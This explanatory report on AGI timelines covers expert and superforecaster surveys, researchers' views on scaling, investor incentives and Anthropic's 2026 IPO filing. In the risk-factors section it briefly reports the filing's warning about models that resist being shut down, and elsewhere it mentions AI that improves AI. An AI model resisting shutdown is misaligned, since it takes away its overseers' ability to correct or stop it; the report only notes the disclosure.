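In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel's definition of AGI requires a commercial system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same post instead requires the system to beat the best human performance on the vast majority of such tasks.

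The 2050 date also assumes that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying that by the 50% chance implied by a median year suggests only about a 40% chance of such agreement by 2050. This is rough, since the two medians need not come from the same person. Panelists are also predicting each other's verdicts, which is easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP*, its first presentation of the panel, after readers found an error involving this kind of question.

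Definitions explain only part of the disagreement between the sources, so who answers and how the question is asked must matter too. AI Impacts includes physical tasks, which the panel leaves out, so its milestone should come later. But its date is eight years earlier, and its respondents answered well before the panel did.

AI Impacts' two dates show how much the wording matters. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably take over every occupation, yet the date for occupations is 56 years later. AI Impacts has no clear explanation for the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists such framing effects among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with the risk that surveys attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts also suspects a bias in the other direction, because researchers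 at leading AI companies are probably underrepresented now that those companies publish less at the venues it samples from.

Changes in the answers to the same question are more informative. AI Impacts' date for machines doing every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The date for every occupation also moved earlier, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 and then 2098. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Metaculus forecasters' median date for the first general AI system was 2062 in 2020, thirty years later than it is now.

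Earlier forecasts were not always so late. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. High-level machine intelligence here meant a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, a much easier standard than doing every task better than people.

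The median forecasts also come with wide uncertainty. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert on the institute's panel gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 75% chance that it arrives by 2065. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half the variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The vast majority of the panel's forecasts were far more cautious than AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence.

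The same experts do expect rapid progress in software. Their median date for a model that completes eight-hour programming tasks 80% of the time is 2030, two decades before their date for AGI. They evidently think a system that succeeds at such tasks would still need to improve a great deal before it could outperform professionals in every office job.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, concentrates on coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes its milestone, the Automated Coder, as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. A company could reach this milestone with an AI that still misjudges what is in a photograph. In August 2026 the group moved its forecast dates slightly earlier and was somewhat more confident in them. Its original forecasting model relied on METR's time horizons,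 so it was limited by METR's difficulty in measuring long tasks.

### Doubting scale and expecting AGI soon

A researcher can think that scaling current methods will probably fail and still expect AGI within twenty years, because other researchers may find what is missing. Let s be the chance that current methods get there by a given date, and q the chance that new ideas do so in time if current methods don't. The total chance is

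P = s + (1 − s) × q

Someone who gives current methods only a 25% chance of reaching human-level performance by 2042 arrives at a 50% chance overall if q, the chance that new methods succeed if current ones don't, is one in three. That is not an extreme estimate, given that thousands of well-funded researchers will be looking for new methods in that time.

The same reasoning applies to Demis Hassabis, who gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. Suppose that existing techniques would reach AGI by some date if nothing is missing, and that researchers have an even chance of finding any missing ideas by then. The total chance of AGI by that date is then 75%, so he can be fairly confident about AGI while being quite unsure whether scaling alone will produce it.

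In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan's team at University College London found a similar combination of views in a survey of 4,260 AI researchers. Of these, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The team did not define AGI, and only about 4% of the people invited responded. Still, 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the result suggests that academic researchers can expect AGI without much faith in scaling.

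Better evidence would come from asking the same people both questions. The news site Cybernews did so in a small poll of 103 researchers in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the answers were:

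- AGI already exists: 22.3%
- it will arrive within two years: 24.3%
- it will arrive in three to five years: 19.4%
- it needs a fundamental breakthrough: 52.4%
- current methods are enough: 19.4%
- current methods may be enough: 26.2%

The first three answers add up to 68 people, and 54 people thought a breakthrough was necessary. With only 103 respondents, at least 19 must be in both groups. If nobody who thinks AGI already exists also thinks it needs a breakthrough, at least 19 people expect both the breakthrough and AGI within five years. For superintelligence, Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that the share who think a breakthrough is necessary rises to 69.6%.

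The fall from AAAI's 76% to Cybernews's 52% may reflect a change of opinion since 2024, but it doesn't establish one, because the surveys had different respondents and questions. The Cybernews poll was also small, with a margin of error of about ten points.

It is also hard to decide what counts as a new idea. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks was arguably one in 2024, and companies now treat it as part of their standard method. If a later version of that method reaches AGI, people who bet on broad scaling could claim to have been right, and so could AAAI survey respondents who said that scaling current approaches was unlikely to work.

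### What leading researchers say now

Among well-known researchers who think AGI needs more than scale, LeCun proposes the biggest change, since he would replace language models with predictive world models. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the central component of an AI system. So far companies have moved in the opposite direction, but the five-year period doesn't end until 2030.

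Gary Marcus wants hybrids that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In a 2025 essay he argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated this approach, because they did much better when they could run code. The companies regard the same tools as part of their existing method, so the disagreement on this point is mainly about who predicted that the tools would work. In September 2026 Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, the newspaper Expansión reported.

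Despite his doubts about how models learn, Sutskever said in his 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that a system that learns like a human was 5 to 20 years away.

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so he gives a model little credit for skills it needed enormous amounts of data to learn. His company, Ndea, combines deep learning with a search for short programs that explain new examples. He too has shortened his estimate of the time until AGI, which he said in 2025 had gone from about ten years to about five.

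Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist on AAAI's panel, objects to the networks themselves. He told Live Science that current methods train feedforward circuits, which have to be enormous to represent some concepts even approximately. He thinks this is why the methods need so much data and why the trained systems have gaps that let ordinary players beat "superhuman" Go programs. Reasoning models avoid some limits of a single pass through the network by writing out intermediate steps, but this doesn't address his objection about data.

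Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the clearest advocate of extending present methods. He has long argued that progress depends mainly on computing power, plenty of varied data, long enough training and an objective that keeps working at larger scales, which he calls the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. He counts reinforcement learning as one such objective. In January 2026 he wrote that "powerful AI", which he defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could be as little as one or two years away, though it might take much longer. By September he was calling for companies to slow down.

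That month OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that Astra might mark the start of the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. Hassabis, who gives even odds, is between these two camps.

People inside AI companies generally seem to expect faster progress than academics do. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical that AI research would speed itself up explosively. Company researchers see unreleased models and know how much their colleagues use them, which may give them better information. They also have more to gain if the optimistic view is right, but LeCun, Sutskever and Chollet stand to gain from their own views too, because each has a company built around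 his alternative to scaling.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Experts have often underestimated progress on specific tests. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. The experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave it 2.3%. AI reached that level in July 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

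The institute's panel was again too cautious in the spring of 2026, at least about the timing. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos. In under three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected by December.

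Sceptics have made similar mistakes. In March 2022 Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, and GPT-4 followed a year later. He says he meant that reliability and reasoning would not improve enough with scale, a claim that is easier to defend but harder to test. But he was right that AGI would not arrive in 2025.

Predictions of imminent general intelligence have a poor record going back decades. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. AAAI attributes several "winters", periods when the field lost support, to this kind of over-promising. In April 2024 Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human within two years. GPT-6 Astra came out five months after that deadline and still scores almost 40 points below ordinary annotators on Humanity's Sixth Sense.

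These well-known cases may not be representative, because people remember surprising successes and embarrassing failures better than forecasts that were roughly right. But they suggest that researchers are too slow to expect a high score on a well-defined test and too quick to expect a machine that can do everything. This fits the pattern in METR's results and in ordinary office work, where models do best on tasks with checkable answers. Experts underestimated progress in mathematics and programming, but that alone doesn't justify moving their 2050 forecast for AGI earlier, because that date depends mostly on how long other kinds of work will take.

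Forecasts about the speed of AI research will soon be easier to check. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), forecasters estimated the chance that AI would compress six years of progress, like that from 2018 to 2024, into two. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. That would require about three times the earlier pace. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 was about twice the company's earlier pace. This is short of threefold and covers only one company, but it suggests that the superforecasters' 8% may be too low.

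## Investor expectations and claims about human-level AI

AI companies need capital, and predicting human-level AI helps them raise it whether or not the prediction is sound. Sceptics therefore argue that such predictions should hardly change anyone's mind.

### How much a predictable claim is worth

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that present methods will reach human level within ten years. A company that is raising money then announces that they will. If the company would say this 90% of the time when it is true and 80% of the time when it is false, the new probability is

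P(true | claim) = (0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27/0.83 ≈ 33%

The announcement raises the probability that the claim is true by only three points, from 30% to 33%. The same claim from a speaker with nothing to gain, who would make it only 20% of the time when it was false, would raise the probability to 66%. The company's silence would change the probability more than its announcement does, lowering it from 30% to about 18%.

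Ten companies making the claim would raise the probability to about 58% if each had judged the matter independently. But they compete for the same investors and hire from the same small group of researchers, so their agreement raises it by much less.

The 80% in this example is invented, and the true figure surely differs between claims. An executive's claim about AGI is better evidence when it includes a date and a test, because it can then be proved wrong, whereas an executive who says only that AGI is "coming soon" risks little.

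### From a forecast to a data centre

Investors value a company by the profits they expect it to make, so a forecast that AI will do much of the world's paid work raises the price they will pay for an AI company's shares. The company sells shares at that price and spends the money on computing. It then needs enough revenue to pay for the computing, and if revenue is slow to arrive, it needs investors to stay optimistic.

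Anthropic is the best-documented case because it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record and another $26 billion in a private sale to technology companies.

Outsiders can check some investment figures better than others. US rules require audited annual accounts in an IPO filing, but the latest quarters may be unaudited. Valuations before a listing come from private deals or from what unnamed investors tell journalists.

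| Anthropic | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Annual accounts, which should be audited |
| Revenue, January–September 2026 | $33.24 billion | Company accounts, unaudited |
| Operating loss, July–September 2026 | $567 million | Company accounts, unaudited |
| Computing and other commitments | $895.4 billion | Company filing |
| Valuation, May 2026 | $965 billion | Private funding round |
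| Valuation, October 2026 | $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion | Press reports of investors' views |
| Valuation at the IPO price | $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion with all promised shares | Price investors paid |

The annual figure comes from Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, which also gives a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* attributes $94 billion of that loss to an accounting adjustment. Some investors had lent Anthropic money under agreements that let them take shares instead of repayment. That right became more valuable as the company's value rose, and accountants record the increase as a loss. The operating loss for the nine months, which excludes this adjustment, was about $1.3 billion.

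Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace. Its commitments total $895.4 billion, about thirteen years of revenue at the same pace. It can pay for now, because $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months and it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that Anthropic expects to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion for computing on top of those commitments.

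Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, explains that the commitments span about two decades and that Anthropic lost money in the third quarter mainly because it rented extra computers at short notice. Revenue grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, after more than doubling from the first to the second. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, treats this slowdown in growth as the main news in the filing.

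### Whether the valuation assumes human-level AI

By a rough calculation, the company's revenue would have to grow by about 42% a year for five years, from $68 billion to about $390 billion, to justify the IPO price. This assumes that investors want a return of 10% a year over that period, that they will then pay 25 times annual profit for the company, and that a quarter of its revenue is profit. At that return, the company's value would have to rise from $1.5 trillion to $2.4 trillion, which implies an annual profit of about $97 billion.

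That is very fast for such a large company, but Anthropic grew by more than that in a single quarter. It could conceivably get there by selling an excellent programming assistant that still can't count the blocks in a child's puzzle. Investors can therefore pay this price without believing in human-level AI, and sceptics who say the whole valuation depends on that belief are oversimplifying. A slower-growing or less profitable company would need to make more ambitious claims to justify such a price.

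Some of the investors also make chips or sell computing, which gives them a second reason to invest. They include every buyer in the private sale: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Amazon and Google each hold more than $100 billion of Anthropic's shares at the IPO price. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has in turn agreed to spend about $121 billion on Google's cloud, and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Anthropic has also promised up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's SpaceX.

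Money also flows the other way. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. A supplier that invests a billion dollars may get much of it back in orders, so its investment is weaker evidence of confidence in the technology than the same sum from a pension fund. But these companies know the industry well, and some could lose a great deal if demand fell short of expectations.

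Anthropic's rivals need money on a similar scale. SpaceX raised $75 billion in its own IPO in June. That month, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out. OpenAI has filed confidentially for an IPO, so the public can't yet read its accounts.

### What Anthropic told investors about its technology

A prospectus is better evidence than an interview, because US law makes a company liable for materially false statements in it. But courts generally consider vague optimism too imprecise to sue over, and Anthropic's prospectus contains some of it. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, quote the company's belief that AI will "rapidly transform every sector of the global economy" and have more impact than electricity or the internet.

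The numbers in the filing are more modest. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* notes that Anthropic cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI's total economic impact through 2031 will be $22.5 trillion, and calls it probably too low. World output is about $118 trillion a year, so if the estimate covers six years, it amounts to roughly 3% of output over that period. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the economy would presumably change by far more than that.

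In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement (AI that improves AI), as Anthropic's core business plan. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement. In its amended filing of 2 November, Anthropic added that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

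That statement helps to sell shares, but it also has a drawback, since Rijo reports that crossing the threshold would trigger extra safety rules. METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration also supports Anthropic's statement, though building models faster is different from building one that matches people.

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Over the preceding year, the company's workforce grew by about 170%, to roughly 5,300. Anthropic would have much less reason to hire so many people if Claude could already do everything the company's engineers and salespeople do. But revenue grew far faster than staff, so each employee may well be getting more done with Claude's help.

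### Ninety-three pages of warnings

Anthropic devotes 93 of the 335 pages of its IPO filing to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words in the risk section, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that resist being shut down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company doubts whether the entire insurance industry could cover the worst accidents.

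Some critics regard such warnings as a kind of advertising, because they imply that the product is powerful enough to endanger humanity. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and plays it down to sound like a normal company.

Anthropic may also have listed these risks for legal protection, since a company that has warned investors about a danger is harder to sue when it materialises. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the IPO expert Jay Ritter says that companies commonly disclose long lists of risks. Anthropic therefore loses little by including the warnings, and their length is weak evidence of how capable its models are. The warnings also concern danger, which doesn't require human-level performance. A program that is excellent at breaking into computers could do enormous damage even if it were very bad at following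 a tangled line.

### When the definition of AGI is worth money

Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, announcing AGI would have had financial consequences. Microsoft, which first invested in OpenAI in 2019, had rights only to OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and its board would decide when the company had built one.

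In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the two companies had also agreed on a financial definition of AGI, under which OpenAI would reach it when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. A system could meet that definition while failing many of the tests in earlier sections. A system that matched people at every task would not meet it if competition kept its price close to its running cost.

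Under the original terms, OpenAI could have withheld its best technology from Microsoft after declaring AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain from declaring it early and Microsoft stood to gain from disputing the declaration. In October 2025, the companies revised the agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any built after AGI. The panel's verdict would still have affected how long OpenAI shared its revenue with Microsoft.

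Elon Musk, who had a rival AI company, used the same clause in a lawsuit in February 2024, arguing that GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. GPT-4o, a later model, scored about 5% on the first version of ARC-AGI. Musk's claim shows that a financial or legal interest can lead someone to exaggerate a competitor's product as well as their own.

### Statements that cost the speaker something

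An executive who plays down the technology deserves more attention than one who promotes it, for the same reason that silence is informative. Suppose the head of an AI company would admit to slowing progress 2% of the time if human-level AI were near, and 10% of the time if it were not. If the probability that it is near starts at the same 30%, the admission would lower it to about 8%, because the admission is five times as likely when human-level AI is not near.

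In August 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. Saying so was against his interest, since OpenAI depended on those investors. But he also called AI the most important development in a very long time, so he was talking more about prices than technical progress.

In September 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year, citing safety concerns. Waiting delays OpenAI's access to a large source of money, which makes the statement more credible than an ordinary expression of concern. But he may have had other reasons. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already weighing the advantages of staying private when it announced its confidential filing in June.

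Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety requires. Such a promise is easy to make until keeping it requires the company to delay something. Saini and Wang note that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

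An actual pause in training would be stronger evidence. Anthropic will owe SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised computers are running, even if it leaves them idle. It could use some of them to serve customers instead, but a long pause would still be expensive. Such a pause would prove that Anthropic sincerely thought its models were dangerous, but not that it was right or that the models were close to human level.

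Honest figures can also lower a company's valuation. In October 2026, some current and prospective investors valued Anthropic at about $2 trillion. A week later, after the company had disclosed some of its finances at an investor event, they valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Share prices around the world were also falling, so the disclosure may not explain the whole drop. Still, the risk of a lower valuation is one reason to trust a company's accounts more than its forecasts.

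### Sceptics raise money too

LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion on the view that language models are a dead end. If language models were about to reach human level, few people would want to fund an alternative, so LeCun now has a financial reason to say that they won't. As in the probability example, he would probably make the claim whether or not it was true, so his making it now is weak evidence for it.

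LeCun's earlier statements are better evidence. He was already making this argument while he worked at Meta, which was spending heavily on language models. Contradicting his employer's strategy in public could have hurt his position there, and he had no company of his own to promote. He therefore probably believes what he says, though he could still be wrong.

Other alternatives have attracted large sums. Fei-Fei Li's World Labs and David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence each raised about a billion dollars in 2026, according to press reports. Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable to build systems that learn mainly from their own experience through reinforcement learning. Investors in these companies may simply be hedging. Someone who holds shares in a language-model company can put a little money into a rival approach in case progress on language models stalls.

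Far more money is at stake on the optimistic side. Anthropic raised over $107 billion in November, about a hundred times as much as LeCun's AMI Labs. But founders' incentives depend on what they personally stand to gain, and a billion dollars is enough to influence most people, so the funding gap doesn't make LeCun a hundred times more trustworthy. Critics without a start-up may also have interests, such as selling books or newsletters, or protecting a reputation that depends on an old prediction.

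AMI's chief executive predicted that companies would adopt the "world model" label to raise funds. His prediction deserves more weight because he was admitting that his own company's label would become less meaningful, which he had little reason to do unless he believed it.

There is good evidence that labels alone can attract money. In 2001 the finance researchers Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that had taken internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, the shares gained about 74% more than expected, and companies with little internet business gained about as much as the others. In 2019 the investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups described as AI companies and found no evidence that AI was important to the product in about 40% of them. It also found that AI start-ups attracted 15% to 50%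 more funding than other software companies.

These studies concern labels, which are easier to count than forecasts. A researcher could test the sceptics' charge directly by collecting dated predictions of human-level AI from many executives and comparing those made shortly before a funding round with those made shortly after. If the same people regularly predicted earlier dates before a round than after it, and no new test results explained the difference, their forecasts would be hard to defend as purely technical judgements.

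### Whether share prices are evidence

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so their collective judgement might be more reliable than anyone's public statements. By this reasoning, Anthropic's valuation of more than a trillion dollars is evidence that its technology will achieve a great deal.

The trouble is that a share price combines several unknowns. Suppose Anthropic would be worth $10 trillion if it built human-level AI and $1 trillion if it didn't. A price of $1.5 trillion then implies a chance p of human-level AI, where

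1.5 = 10p + 1 × (1 − p), so p ≈ 6%

The same price implies about an 11% chance of human-level AI if the company would be worth only $500 billion without it, and no chance if the company would be worth $1.5 trillion anyway. The $10 trillion is also uncertain, because competitors might build equally good systems and drive prices down, or a government might nationalize the company, which is among the political risks that Nolan lists from the filing. An investor could therefore be certain that human-level AI is coming and still think the shares are too expensive.

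Prices also move for reasons unrelated to the technology. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day and soon fell 11%, to about $99, although Claude's capabilities had not changed. Analysts' valuations also varied widely, with Morningstar estimating a fair value of $92 a share and Melius Research setting a two-year target of $155. Lukas Muehlbauer of the research firm IPOX told The Korea Times that some of the demand may come from investors who don't want to miss a rare opportunity.

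Movements in the market as a whole are also hard to interpret as evidence about human-level AI. Saini and Wang describe a worldwide fall in share prices in October 2026, as investors began to doubt that data centres would earn enough to justify the money borrowed to build them. Those investors were judging costs and timing. An AI system could match people at most office work and still ruin its investors if its makers had borrowed too much or had to sell it too cheaply.

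### The argument from interest rates

Some economists prefer to look at interest rates, which don't depend on any one company's profits. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued from rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI, meaning AI that would either make economic growth explode or kill everyone, within the next few decades. They relied on a standard relationship:

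r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. ρ measures how much people prefer spending now to spending later, g is the rate at which they expect their consumption to grow, and θ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today, so interest rates have to be higher to attract savings. A risk of extinction also gives people less reason to save, which raises ρ.

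With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and expected growth of 2% a year, the real rate would be 3%. If people saw a 10% chance of 30% growth instead, expected growth would rise to 4.8% and the real rate to 5.8%. Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2% when Chow and his colleagues wrote.

Critics argue that interest rates may not rise even if some investors expect transformative AI. A trader who bets on rising rates may lose money for many years before being proved right. The winnings would be worthless if AI killed everyone and would hardly matter if it made everyone rich. So the few people who strongly expect transformative AI may not bet enough to move a market as large as government bonds. People who fear that AI will take their jobs might also save more, which would push rates down.

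Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi took a different approach in 2025 and examined bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple model above, this would mean that investors came to expect slower growth or saw extreme outcomes as less likely. Neither change would be expected if each release had persuaded investors that transformative AI was closer. There were few releases, though, and bond yields respond to much other news.

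Saini and Wang report that borrowing costs and bond yields were rising in October 2026. Expectations of transformative AI could have contributed to the rise, but heavy borrowing to build data centres and fear of inflation also raise rates, so it could have happened even if nobody in the market believed in AGI.

Interest rates are also a poor guide to whether AI will reach human-level performance in the weaker senses of the term. A system that matched experts on most tests might add only about a percentage point to growth if firms adopted it slowly. The argument from interest rates therefore applies best to the strongest forecasts, in which AI transforms the whole economy within a few years.

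### Why motive does not settle the matter

A company's financial interest in a claim doesn't show that the claim is false. Anthropic gains if investors believe that language models will keep improving, and AMI Labs gains if they believe the opposite. Language models either can reach human level or can't, so at least one of the companies must be right about that, even though both have a financial motive.

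Drug companies, like AI companies, profit from saying that their products work. Regulators therefore ask for a controlled trial instead of taking a company's word or concluding that its drug is useless. The result counts even though the company paid for the trial, provided that outsiders can check how it was done. For AI, the nearest equivalents are tests with unpublished questions and investigations by outsiders such as METR. Anthropic removed METR's most informative evidence, which is a better reason for doubt than the company's share price.

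People who already expect human-level AI are more likely to start or join an AI company, so insiders would be more optimistic than outsiders even if money had no influence on anyone's opinion. Amodei has said that he first set out his "big blob of compute" hypothesis in 2017, four years before he co-founded Anthropic. His later wealth can't have caused that belief, although it may make him slower to give it up.

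Investment can also affect whether the forecasts come true. The $107 billion that Anthropic raised will pay for computing power and researchers, which makes success more likely if the approach is sound. If investors lost confidence and stopped paying for larger models, progress might slow sharply before anyone had found out whether scaling works. Investors could run out of patience even if the sceptics were wrong about the technology, so a crash would not show that scaling had failed. The New Republic reports that AI stocks accounted for nearly three-quarters of the gains in the S&P 500 share index in 2026, so a loss of confidence would affect much more than one company.
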